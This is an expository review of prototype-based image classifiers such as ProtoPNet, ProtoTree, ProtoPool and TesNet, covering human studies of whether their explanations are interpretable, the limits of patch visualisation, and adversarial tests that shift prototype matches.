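The result does not depend on the negative weights. If the last stage of training reduced them to zero, the totals would be 2.5 and 2.8, and B would still win. At the starting weights, a class's total equals 1.5 times the sum for its own prototypes minus half the sum for all prototypes. The amount subtracted is the same for every class, so the class whose own prototypes have the largest sum always wins.

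A prototype network can choose a class even when no part of the image closely resembles any of that class's prototypes. If class C has ten prototypes that each score 0.7, while class D has one that scores 5.0 and nine that each score 0.2, the sums are 7.0 for C and 6.8 for D. The network chooses C because its ten weak matches have the higher sum, although one patch of the image strongly resembles a prototype of D.

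Training makes such cases less likely because part of its objective penalizes distance between the image's patches and the prototypes of the right species. But that penalty depends only on the closest pair of patch and prototype, so once one prototype matches well, the other nine can match poorly without increasing it. The rest of the objective rewards the network for giving the right species a larger total than the others, whatever mixture of strong and weak matches produces it.

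### From understanding the prototypes to understanding the decision

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, doubt the usual assumption that people can understand these networks' decisions if they can understand the prototypes. Before testing several of the networks on people, they distinguish whether a person can recognise what a prototype shows, whether the matched region of the new image looks similar to it, and whether the decision itself makes sense. A network could have recognisable prototypes and similar-looking matches but still reach the right class through prototypes unrelated to that class.

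The assumption is more plausible here than for many other explanations. ProtoPNet combines its scores in a weighted sum, so there is no order to follow and the scores don't interact. Elhadri and colleagues say researchers consider the network inherently interpretable partly for this reason and partly because its decision uses only the prototypes. A person with all the scores and weights could work out the answer by hand.

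With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, ProtoPNet's final layer has 400,000 weights, which is too many to follow in practice. Like Lipton's linear model with thousands of inputs, it can be examined part by part, but a reader can't hold the whole in mind, and its inputs don't have names. In the woodpecker walkthrough, the head scores 6.499 and the wing scores 4.392. A reader who agrees that both look right still needs the scores of the other eight woodpecker prototypes, and the totals for competing species, to see why the woodpecker won.

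Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8% by adding the totals of three ProtoPNets. They write that the combined model keeps the same interpretable form, only with more prototypes. This is true of each match and of the way the matches combine, but there are now up to 6,000 prototypes, so the full decision takes about three times as long to check. A test of single prototypes could not detect this change.

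The parts can also be harder to understand alone than in context. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examines prototypes from ProtoPNet and a tree-shaped successor. In context, a prototype's resemblance to a patch of the test image is usually apparent, but the prototype is often hard to identify by itself. One shows part of a bird's black body, which means little in isolation.

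### Networks that combine or form prototypes differently

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the sum with a decision tree, called ProtoTree, that branches at each node on whether a particular prototype is present. During training, the network sends each image down both branches with different weights and multiplies the weights along each path. But the finished tree can follow a single path without losing accuracy. It has about 200 prototypes for the birds and uses about eight per image.

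In ProtoTree, the effect of a match depends on the questions before it, as in an ordered list of rules. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, also object that a path through the tree can consist entirely of features the image lacks. A tree might identify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, but many other species lack these too.

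Their alternative, ProtoPool, keeps the sum but lets species share a pool of 202 prototypes. Each species uses at most ten, and its weights for all the others start at zero. ProtoPool scores a match by how far the best patch exceeds the image's average, so a prototype of plain sky scores low if the whole background resembles it. If every species used ten prototypes, each prototype would be shared by about ten species on average, so a single match would say less about which species is shown than it does in ProtoPNet.

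*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of prototypes that are summed to score a class. Its network gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, allows no negative weights and sets most weights to zero. As a result, one explanation shown in the paper needs only three prototypes for the correct class. If an image contains no relevant prototypes, the network can leave it unclassified.

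*Beyond L₂* (2026) notes that in PIP-Net, only the prototypes with non-zero weights for a class contribute to its total score, whereas in a traditional ProtoPNet every prototype slightly influences every class. A short list of prototypes therefore fully accounts for a class's score in PIP-Net. To see why that class scored higher than another, a reader also needs the other class's list.

Other designs change the prototypes. TesNet (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*) trains the prototypes of each class to be orthogonal, meaning that their vectors point in unrelated directions, so that they represent different things. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) builds each prototype from several small pieces that can shift position to fit the new image. According to Davoodi and colleagues, SPARROW adds training penalties that favour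 distinct prototypes with narrow meanings. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several training patches for each prototype, because a single patch may leave people unsure what the prototype stands for. These changes may make single prototypes easier to read, but they alone don't make a sum of many matches easier to follow. TesNet, for example, starts with the same weights of 1 and −0.5 as ProtoPNet.

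### Prototype networks in 2025 and 2026

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from leading venues, beginning with ProtoPNet's conference publication in 2019. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. They caution that their search may have missed some work and that four of the 2023 papers were surveys, but they suggest that unsolved problems may also have slowed the field. Researchers have applied prototype networks to power-grid inspection, brain scans and chest X-rays, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), but Elhadri and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to use them than black-box models.

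The main problem the survey identifies is the number and quality of the prototypes. A small set is easier to read, but a larger one allows the network to learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number. Training the same network twice can also produce different prototypes. The survey finds no agreement on how to evaluate the explanations. It argues that these networks are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because they learn their prototypes without guidance about what people would understand.

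Newer designs have not removed the difficulty. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net often encounter prototypes without a clear meaning. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhu, Fan and colleagues, observes that prototypes still tend to be repetitive. If three of a species' ten prototypes show the same striped wing, the network counts that wing three times in the total, but a person who judges the prototypes one by one will find nothing wrong with any of them.

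*ProtoSolo* (2025) bases each classification on a single prototype, on the grounds that several together are hard to follow. It reports accuracy on birds and cars that matches that of other interpretable networks. The design also does not replace prototypes with training patches, because the sudden change can harm classification, and it compares feature maps that cover more of the image. With the scores in the worked example, a network that decided by the single best match would choose A instead of B. A person who understood that match would also know which class had won.

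## Human tests of prototype explanations, by part and as a whole

Two research groups tested whether people can use ProtoPNet's explanations, and their results seem to conflict. In the 2022 study, participants who compared explanations for four bird species picked the right species 54.5% of the time. In the 2023 study, participants correctly predicted the network's choice 96% of the time. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what participants could see.

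### Believing one explanation and choosing between four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) report what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a set of tasks for comparing different kinds of explanation. The team recruited 950 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, for 19 studies of 50 people each. For comparison, they included two methods that colour the important regions of an image. GradCAM explains an ordinary classifier after training, and BagNet classifies images by adding up evidence from small regions.

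In the *agreement task*, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for one prediction, then rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was right. Each person judged ten photographs, five of which the network had misclassified. In the *distinction task*, participants saw explanations for four species, all based on the same photograph, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues treat this as their main task because people who have to compare explanations can't just accept whatever they see.

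Neither task showed the names of the species. Participants therefore had to rely on the explanations instead of on what they knew about birds. The results for birds were:

| Method | Believed when the prediction was right | Believed when the prediction was wrong | Correct species chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
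| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Kim and colleagues interpret the high figures for wrong predictions as confirmation bias, since people who get an explanation tend to believe the prediction. ProtoPNet's explanations still helped a little, as participants believed wrong predictions about 20 percentage points less often than right ones. The 53.6% figure is statistically indistinguishable from half, because there were only 50 participants and they differed so much.

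A person can judge the parts of an explanation correctly and still believe a wrong prediction. Two species of sparrow, for example, can have almost identical heads. If the network mistakes one for the other and shows two matching heads, a person may correctly agree that the heads match while accepting the wrong species. A test of that match alone would count this as a success.

The last column covers only photographs that the networks had classified correctly. Kim and colleagues left misclassified photographs out of this task for the prototype networks because the explanations were already so demanding. The correct species was therefore always the one the network had chosen, so the task was also a kind of forward simulation with four options. It was probably also easier than a test that included the network's mistakes. With GradCAM and BagNet explanations of misclassified photographs, participants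 found the correct species only 26.4% and 32.0% of the time, respectively.

### What participants did not see

A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction shows ten prototypes, the photographs they come from, maps of where each one matched, the similarity scores, the weights and the totals. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, participants saw only the prototypes, their source photographs and the matched regions. The researchers left out the rest and shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet normally lists from highest score to lowest, so that people would judge similarity without hints from the network. They showed explanations for at most four of the 200 species.

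Even in this reduced version, the ProtoPNet studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the studies with coloured regions, although participants in the distinction task saw four photographs instead of ten.

Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree even more. The tree had 511 nodes and took up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the final version of the distinction task, participants saw the network's answers for all but the last two steps. They judged whether the prototype at each remaining node was present in the photograph, and their two answers led to one of four species.

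Participants reached the right species 33.8% of the time. If their two answers were independent and equally accurate, each was right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. So they were only slightly better than chance at deciding whether a single prototype was present, even though the network had already made most of the decisions leading to the species.

### Following a tree without seeing what the network sees

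To check whether participants understood decision trees, Kim and colleagues introduced ProtoTree with a small tree that sorted pictures of fruit into five classes using three questions. After one worked example, participants did two exercises on this tree, and 86.5% of their answers were correct.

When the same people judged whether ProtoTree's predictions were right, they were correct 53.6% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. (The separate figures for right and wrong predictions average 51.6%, so the paper contains a small inconsistency.) In another version of the study, participants marked the first step in the tree they disagreed with, and were then correct 52.8% of the time. Neither result was significantly better than chance.

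The fruit tree was much smaller than ProtoTree, so the comparison does not fully separate the difficulty of judging prototypes from the difficulty of following a long path. But participants also did badly in the distinction task, where they had only two steps left to judge, fewer than the number of questions in the fruit tree. They could follow a tree when they understood its questions, but they often gave a different answer from the network when asked whether a patch resembled something in the photograph.

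The similarity ratings support this explanation. In the agreement task for ProtoTree and in both tasks for ProtoPNet, participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matched region, on a scale from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("similar"). For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's own scores (0.06).

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 for the two tasks, neither statistically significant, and conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently. They treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because the network's closest match has rank 1. The published p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 correspond to about ten data points each. With so few, even a correlation of −0.52 can't be distinguished from zero, so these figures neither establish agreement nor rule it out.

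Participants' ratings did agree with their own decisions. In the ProtoPNet studies, they rated the prototypes of the species they considered correct 2.9 on average, and those of the species they rejected about 2.0. The supplementary material for *HIVE* interprets this as a sign that people understood how the network reasons. They chose the species whose prototypes looked most similar, just as the network chooses the one whose prototypes score highest. If so, they understood how the network combines prototype similarities, but the values they combined differed from the network's.

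With BagNet, by contrast, people knew how to combine the parts but could not do it accurately. BagNet chooses the class whose coloured map contains the most evidence in total. This rule is simple, but people found it hard to add up the colours by eye. Participants saw four maps and also had to say which class BagNet had chosen. They were right 50.4% of the time when BagNet had classified the bird correctly and 30.0% of the time when it had not.

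Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how well they did. After the introduction to ProtoPNet in the distinction task, they rated their understanding of the method at 4.1 on average, where 4 meant "good". After learning their scores, they lowered this to 3.7. Across all the studies, several people wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote that they had expected worse.

### Objections to HIVE

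Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE unsuitable for judging prototype networks, and they designed their own experiments to avoid its faults. They object that HIVE assumes every piece of an explanation is interpretable by itself. As a counterexample, they show a prototype that highlights irrelevant background.

This objection is only partly fair. Kim and colleagues tested the matches by asking people to rate them, and the disagreement between people and networks was one of their main findings. They did not ask whether people could recognise a prototype by itself, though, and similarity ratings don't measure this. Two patches of blurred leaves may look very similar without meaning anything to anyone. The distinction task does not assume that every prototype is readable. If some are not, participants will score lower, but their scores can't be used to identify which prototypes were responsible.

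Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE presents the evidence differently from how the network uses it, because it sorts the prototypes by class and hides the scores. Hiding the scores is a serious problem because ProtoPNet adds them up, and people can't tell from the pictures which class has the larger total. The 54.5% result therefore measures how well people can identify the answer from the look of the patches alone, and can't show how they would do with the complete explanation.

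Sorting the prototypes by class distorts ProtoPNet much less. The network calculates a separate total for each class, so showing a class's prototypes together is closer to its calculation than a single list ordered by score would be. Sorting by class would be more artificial for ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes, but Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPool.

The remaining objections concern how far HIVE's results can be trusted. People may disagree about what "somewhat similar" means, which makes fine-grained ratings unreliable. This affects the correlations but not the distinction task, in which people made a choice instead of giving a rating. HIVE also tested only two prototype networks, both on the same collection of images. It marked prototypes with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network responds most strongly to the background,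 so participants may sometimes have rated the wrong area.

Finally, Davoodi and colleagues doubt that ordinary people know the differences between 200 bird species well enough for the correct species to be a fair standard. Kim and colleagues chose birds because most people can't identify them, so participants would have to use the explanation. But someone who doesn't know birds may overlook the stripe above the eye that makes a patch informative. An ornithologist might do better with the same explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would involve experts or actual users.

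### Three experiments on three properties

Davoodi and colleagues thought the interpretability of a whole prototype network was too broad to evaluate effectively, so they tested whether people find the prototypes acceptable, whether they find the matched regions similar, and whether they can predict the decision. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool, TesNet, SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. As a baseline, they added ACE, a method that finds recurring patches in a set of images but does not classify anything.

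They also recruited participants on Mechanical Turk but screened them more strictly. In the experiments on prototypes and matches, participants had to answer all seven practice questions correctly before starting, and two of every ten later questions were hidden checks. The researchers outlined the area where the network's response was above 70% instead of drawing rectangles.

In the experiment on single prototypes, participants saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one. Their choices rank the methods but don't show whether any of them is good. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with new images and two more options, "Both" and "None", and collected answers for 1,304 pairs. The instructions defined a good patch as one that contains relevant and identifying parts of the subject and nothing else.

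The experiment on matches had the same structure. Each option paired a prototype with the region it matched in a new image, and participants chose the option whose two marked regions were conceptually closer. The researchers used only prototypes that were important for classifying the image, because a prototype with little influence may not correspond to anything in the image. The version with "Both" and "None" covered 1,984 comparisons.

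The last experiment tested whether participants could predict the network's decision. They saw a new image with the ten prototypes that had responded most strongly to it, the matched regions, a confidence level for each match, and a number that stood for each prototype's class. The strongest match always had a confidence of 100%, and the others were scaled relative to it. Participants then guessed which class number the network had chosen, for 607 such sets in total.

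The table shows the percentages of prototypes that participants accepted, matches they found similar, and decisions they predicted correctly.

| Network | Prototype alone | Prototype with matched region | Full decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
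| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. Davoodi and colleagues regard the dissimilarity between prototypes and their matches as the most serious problem, and it affected every network. The small differences between networks in this column matter less. If the comparisons were evenly distributed, each method appeared about 570 times, so the margin of error is larger than the gap between TesNet and ProtoPNet.

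Participants accepted about as many prototypes from ProtoPool as from Deformable ProtoPNet, and more than from SPARROW. But they predicted fewer than half of ProtoPool's decisions, compared with more than 85% of the other two networks'. Testing single prototypes alone would not have shown that ProtoPool's decisions were the hardest to predict. The match scores were a slightly better guide because ProtoPool's was the lowest, though only by 3 points.

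ProtoPNet did relatively well, although it was the oldest design. When participants had to choose between two matches, without the options "Both" and "None", they preferred ProtoPNet's 64.47% of the time. Only TesNet did better, with 71.88%. Davoodi and colleagues suggest reasons for the weaker results of some later networks. Deformable ProtoPNet's patches are so small that they contain little information. SPARROW's training favours frequently seen patches, which are often background. ProtoPool has fewer prototypes to choose from, so it is less likely to have one that resembles a given image.

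The high scores for single prototypes don't show that the patches explain the classifications. Participants were told to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the image shows a bird, a car or a lion because of this part. A clear picture of a beak passes this test for every bird species. But the network has to distinguish 200 species, and a person may accept the beak without knowing which species it indicates. Participants also weren't asked to say what a patch referred to, so the test only indirectly measures whether the prototype is understandable.

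### When ten prototypes stand in for the network

Nobody can inspect 2,000 prototypes for each image, so researchers often show only the ten with the strongest responses. Davoodi and colleagues tested whether ten are enough. They removed all but the strongest few prototypes for the bird photographs and recorded how often the reduced network chose the same class as the complete one, whether or not that class was correct.

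With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet still reproduced most of their decisions. ProtoPool reproduced only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes and 39% with 100 of its 202.

For the other 88% of images, the ten strongest matches in ProtoPool lead to a different class from the one the network chose. All ten matches may be genuine and understandable to a person, but together they do not account for the decision. The test needs no participants, and it detects a failure that inspecting prototypes one at a time could not reveal.

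In their experiment on decisions, Davoodi and colleagues kept only the images for which the ten strongest prototypes reproduced the network's choice. This was reasonable, because participants could hardly be expected to predict a decision from evidence that points to a different one, but the results apply only to the images that remained. Participants predicted 48.77% of ProtoPool's decisions overall. If they did equally well on birds, where 12% of the images passed the filter, they predicted the decisions for roughly 6% of all the bird images. ProtoPNet's score of 96.01% also leaves out the decisions that depend on more than ten prototypes, which are presumably the hardest to follow.

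### Class numbers beside the patches

The numbers that stood for the classes may have made the task much easier. If seven of the ten prototypes for an image carry the number 14, two carry 52 and one carries 77, a participant can answer 14 without looking at the patches. If the numbers are more evenly divided, adding up the confidence levels for each number will usually give the answer.

This is an inference from the design, since the published scores do not show how participants reached their answers. But the instructions encouraged the shortcut by telling participants to look at the class numbers and explaining that the AI decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The results also fit this inference, because participants predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions even though other participants found only 40% of its matches similar. If people had needed to see the resemblance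 to predict the decision, they should have done much worse. A group that saw the numbers and confidence levels without any pictures would have shown how much the patches contributed.

The numbers may also explain part of ProtoPool's low score. Its prototypes belong to several classes, and Davoodi and colleagues displayed the three most strongly associated classes for each, so participants had up to thirty numbers to count instead of ten and did not know how much weight each one had. Because 200 species share 202 prototypes, a prototype may belong to many more than three classes, and the display would then have omitted most of them. Davoodi and colleagues attribute the low score to the sharing and to the large number of prototypes ProtoPool needs. Both make its decisions harder to explain, but a different display might have produced a different score.

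Adding up confidence levels by class is a legitimate strategy, since it is close to what the network does. The experiment shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's composition once they know the value and class of each part, but not that they learn anything from the patches, since a table of numbers would have served just as well. Kim and colleagues gave participants the patches without the numbers, and they scored 54.5%. The two studies used different images, tasks and versions of the network, so the figures are not directly comparable. Together, they still suggest that people find it easy to combine ProtoPNet's scores but hard to see in the pictures why the scores are what they are.

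Neither study tested whether people could follow a whole ProtoTree decision with its scores. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the experiment on decisions because a ranked list of prototypes does not suit a tree. They considered HIVE's tasks adequate for ProtoTree and wrote that Kim and colleagues had found the tree structure interpretable. But participants did well with the fruit tree, not with ProtoTree. Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE assumes the pieces of an explanation are interpretable, but here they similarly assume that the whole is interpretable because people understand its structure.

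### One prototype for each class

The decisions of a network with only one prototype per class are very easy to follow, because the network picks the class with the closest prototype and there is no sum to work out. While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues found that some networks still classified more than 80% of images correctly under this restriction. TesNet reached about 88% on the seven groups of animals with seven prototypes. However, the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

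The network's classification depends only on how close a photograph is to each prototype relative to the others. If a photograph of a fox is at a distance of 8 from the fox prototype and at least 9 from the six others, the network classifies it correctly, even if 8 is so far that no person would see any resemblance. An explanation that displays the fox prototype beside the photograph suggests that the two look alike, when the classification shows only that the other six prototypes are further away.

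The number of prototypes creates a conflict between the parts and the whole. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a person may be able to remember a small set of prototypes and so understand the network in general, rather than one decision at a time. But a larger set is more likely to include a patch that resembles the new image. They think 40 prototypes are already much harder to keep in mind than 20, and that beyond some limit the exact number stops mattering, since nobody can remember 100 any better than 1,000. Adding prototypes also helps less and less, because many are duplicates. Davoodi and colleagues therefore recommend counting the distinct prototypes and using their three tests to look for a compromise.

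In an earlier version of the paper, Davoodi and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same result. They write that even with few prototypes, it is essential to check both the prototypes and their matches. TesNet's simple composition coincided with worse matches.

### Judging the set of strongest prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people who want to understand a decision should look at the set of strongest prototypes, not only at individual ones. The strongest prototype may be unclear, or look nothing like the region it matched, while the other nine explain the decision well. It may also be clear while the others show that the network reached its decision in a flawed way.

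For example, a network might identify a woodpecker from one good match to a red head and nine matches to tree bark. A person who sees only the head match will approve of the decision. Someone who sees all ten will suspect that the network mostly recognises trees, and will expect it to fail on a woodpecker photographed at a bird table. A poor head match is less worrying if the other nine show the right wing, back and tail.

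The advice is sensible, but the experiments do not show how often either situation occurs. Davoodi and colleagues report their results by network, not by image, so readers cannot tell whether participants predicted decisions more accurately when the prototypes behind them were clear. To find out, researchers would have to collect judgements of the prototypes, the matches and the decision for the same images. Looking at ten prototypes is also not enough for a network like ProtoPool, whose ten strongest usually point to a different class from the one it predicts.

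### User studies in 2026

Later researchers have used only some of these tests. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) used the approach of Davoodi and colleagues to evaluate prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their network first learns prototypes from recordings without diagnoses, then assigns those prototypes to conditions. They compared it with a network that learned its prototypes from recordings with diagnoses.

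Seven final-year medical students judged 20 cases. They considered 91.4% of the new network's prototypes good examples of the predicted diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the other network's. They also found 82.9% of the new network's matches convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other's. The p-value for both differences was 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured the new network on both measures. The sample was small, but the participants had expertise that Kim and colleagues' participants lacked.

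The students preferred the prototypes from the network that was less accurate on the same collection of ECGs. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses may select patterns that help with classification but people do not recognise as typical. They conclude that their prototypes support interpretable explanations. However, the students judged only prototypes and single matches, and only in cases that both networks had classified correctly. Each diagnosis had 14 prototypes, and the study did not test whether anyone could use them to predict the network's decision.

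*PiPS* (2026), which explains how a network divides an image into objects, includes a small user study with 26 valid responses to questions about the quality of the explanations. Such ratings may cover a complete explanation, but a high rating does not show that people can use it. The same is true of participants' impressions of their own understanding in HIVE.

In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) asked about both parts and sets. Their method explains an existing image classifier without retraining it or using its training data. It re-expresses the classifier's internal numbers so that each one tends to respond to a single visual feature, and adjusts the final weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. For each of these numbers, an image generator then produces pictures that trigger a strong response. These artificial pictures, rather than patches of training images,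 serve as the prototypes. An explanation shows the prototypes for the few numbers that contributed most to the predicted class.

In the first half of an online questionnaire, participants judged the parts by rating, on five-point scales, how similar a prototype was to an image, whether they could find its features in the image, and whether the pictures for one feature belonged together. In the second half, they chose between complete sets of prototypes. In one task, they picked the set that best matched an image. One set came from classes to which the classifier had responded strongly, and another from random classes.

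On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, participants chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent. The paper does not give the number of participants or the results of the ratings for single prototypes, so readers can't compare the results for single prototypes with those for whole sets. It is also inconsistent about which of its tasks produced these percentages. The task involves whole sets, but it is easier than predicting a decision, because someone can reject a set from a random class for showing cars instead of birds without knowing how the classifier weighs its evidence.

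Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the classifier's decision. ProDG did best, with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). Borycki and colleagues report that InfoDisent differed significantly from both other methods but that ProDG and EPIC did not differ significantly from each other. This can't be right if they applied the same threshold to all three comparisons, since ProDG and EPIC are the furthest apart. The rankings also reflect only participants' opinions of how faithful the explanations were, which they had no way to check.

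*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a design better suited to the question. It explains a system that drives a simulated racing car, and each prototype is an example of a situation in which the system takes a particular action. The study showed these prototypes to 25 people and no explanation to another 25, and examined how the prototypes affected people's ability to anticipate the system's decisions in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A group without explanations is a better baseline than guessing, because people can often predict how a car will take a bend without help. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each prototype represented its action. In some cases they preferred prototypes chosen by people to those chosen automatically, but only marginally.

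## When the highlighted patch is not what the network responded to

In the bird studies, participants judged regions that researchers had outlined on a photograph. They had to assume that the outline showed what the network had compared. But the networks compare vectors, and a vector can depend on pixels far outside the outline, so a person can agree that two clear pictures of a bird's head match and still be wrong about what produced the score.

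### From a vector to an outline

A convolutional network computes its vectors in layers. In a typical layer, each value depends on a 3 × 3 block of values in the layer before, so a value depends on 5 × 5 pixels of the image after two layers and 7 × 7 after three. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes this area grow much faster. The *receptive field* of a vector is the set of all pixels that can affect it.

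Each vector in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid can depend on much more of the picture than the roughly 2% that its cell covers. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023), the average receptive field is the entire image in most of the networks that researchers had used to produce such vectors. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70% of the image. The receptive field includes every pixel that can affect the vector, however little, so a vector may still depend mostly on the pixels near its own cell. The rectangle that people see is drawn around the top 5% of pixels and is not evidence for or against this.

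ProtoPNet also positions the rectangle by stretching its small map of scores over the photograph, which assumes that the top left cell describes the top left corner. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the grid inside the network would break this correspondence. The rectangles would move, but the classifications would stay the same because ProtoPNet keeps the highest score for each prototype wherever it occurs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* reports that ProtoPool and PIP-Net use the same stretching method, and replaces it with one that traces a score back through the layers to the pixels.

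A badly placed rectangle can also make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) uses a pixel-deletion test to compare the patches drawn by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with those from tracing methods. The tracing methods gave more faithful patches, and the original patches could make a network seem biased when it was not. If a rectangle covers a branch when the network responded to the bird's foot, a viewer will wrongly conclude that the network recognises branches.

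### A head prototype that matches a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, say that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person finds them similar. They argue that pointing out a resemblance explains something only if the network matches the patches for the same reasons a person would. Otherwise the viewer would have to interpret the network's vectors, which nobody can read.

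This condition is demanding because two species may differ by a stripe that most people overlook, and a good classifier should then give a low score to two patches that look alike to those people. A few exceptions would therefore not make the explanations useless. How easily the condition fails, and whether a viewer could notice, matter more.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that a network scores as similar must also look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the usual bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as the backbones, the convolutional networks that compute the vectors. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that had matched a sensible place, such as the head, then searched for noise that would lower the score there and raise it somewhere else. They used projected gradient descent, which changes pixels in small steps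 and keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They took 40 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255.

In one of the printed examples, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had for the head. People can't see the noise, and the network still classified the bird correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

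The researchers selected successes for the printed examples, but they also measured how often the method works. They took 200 random test images that the network had classified correctly and tried the method on the five strongest prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five in 99.5% of the images with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. They did not report this figure for VGG-19. The criterion is looser than the examples suggest, because moving one prototype in five to any other cell, even one beside the head, counted as a success.

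Training the networks on images with added noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues tested whether a match can change when everything inside its box stays the same. They call this *spatial misalignment* and define it as

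Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖

Here f(x) is the grid of vectors for an image x, p is a prototype, and sim is the map of similarity scores between them. The maximum is over every image x̄ that differs from x only outside the highlighted region. If Δ is zero, nothing outside that region affects the match.

Nobody can try every possible change, so the benchmark searches for a harmful one. For each test photograph, it takes the prototype with the highest score, draws a box around the top 10% of pixels, and uses projected gradient descent to lower the score by altering only the pixels outside the box. If b and g are the box and the score before the change, and b′ and g′ are the same afterwards, the four measures are:

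- *location change*: 1 − (area shared by b and b′) / (total area covered by b and b′)
- *activation change*: (g − g′) / g
- *rank change*: r′ − r, where r and r′ are the numbers of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one, before and after
- *accuracy change*: accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones

The first three are averages over the test images. The table gives the results for birds with ResNet-34, averaged over three training runs. "Adjusted" is the best version Sacha and colleagues obtained with their own training method.

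| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, adjusted | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet, adjusted | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, adjusted | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2%, 77.4% |
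| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, adjusted | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9%, 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's strongest match lost almost a quarter of its score on average, although no pixel in its box had changed. With VGG-16, a backbone with a narrower receptive field, the score fell by only 7.0%, but the network was also less accurate to begin with (71.0%).

TesNet was the most robust network, and it stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training penalties. They therefore think its robustness comes from its similarity score, which depends on how far a patch's vector extends in the direction of the prototype instead of on the distance between the two. The difference in scoring also makes activation figures hard to compare between networks, because a 10% drop in one kind of score is not equivalent to a 10% drop in another.

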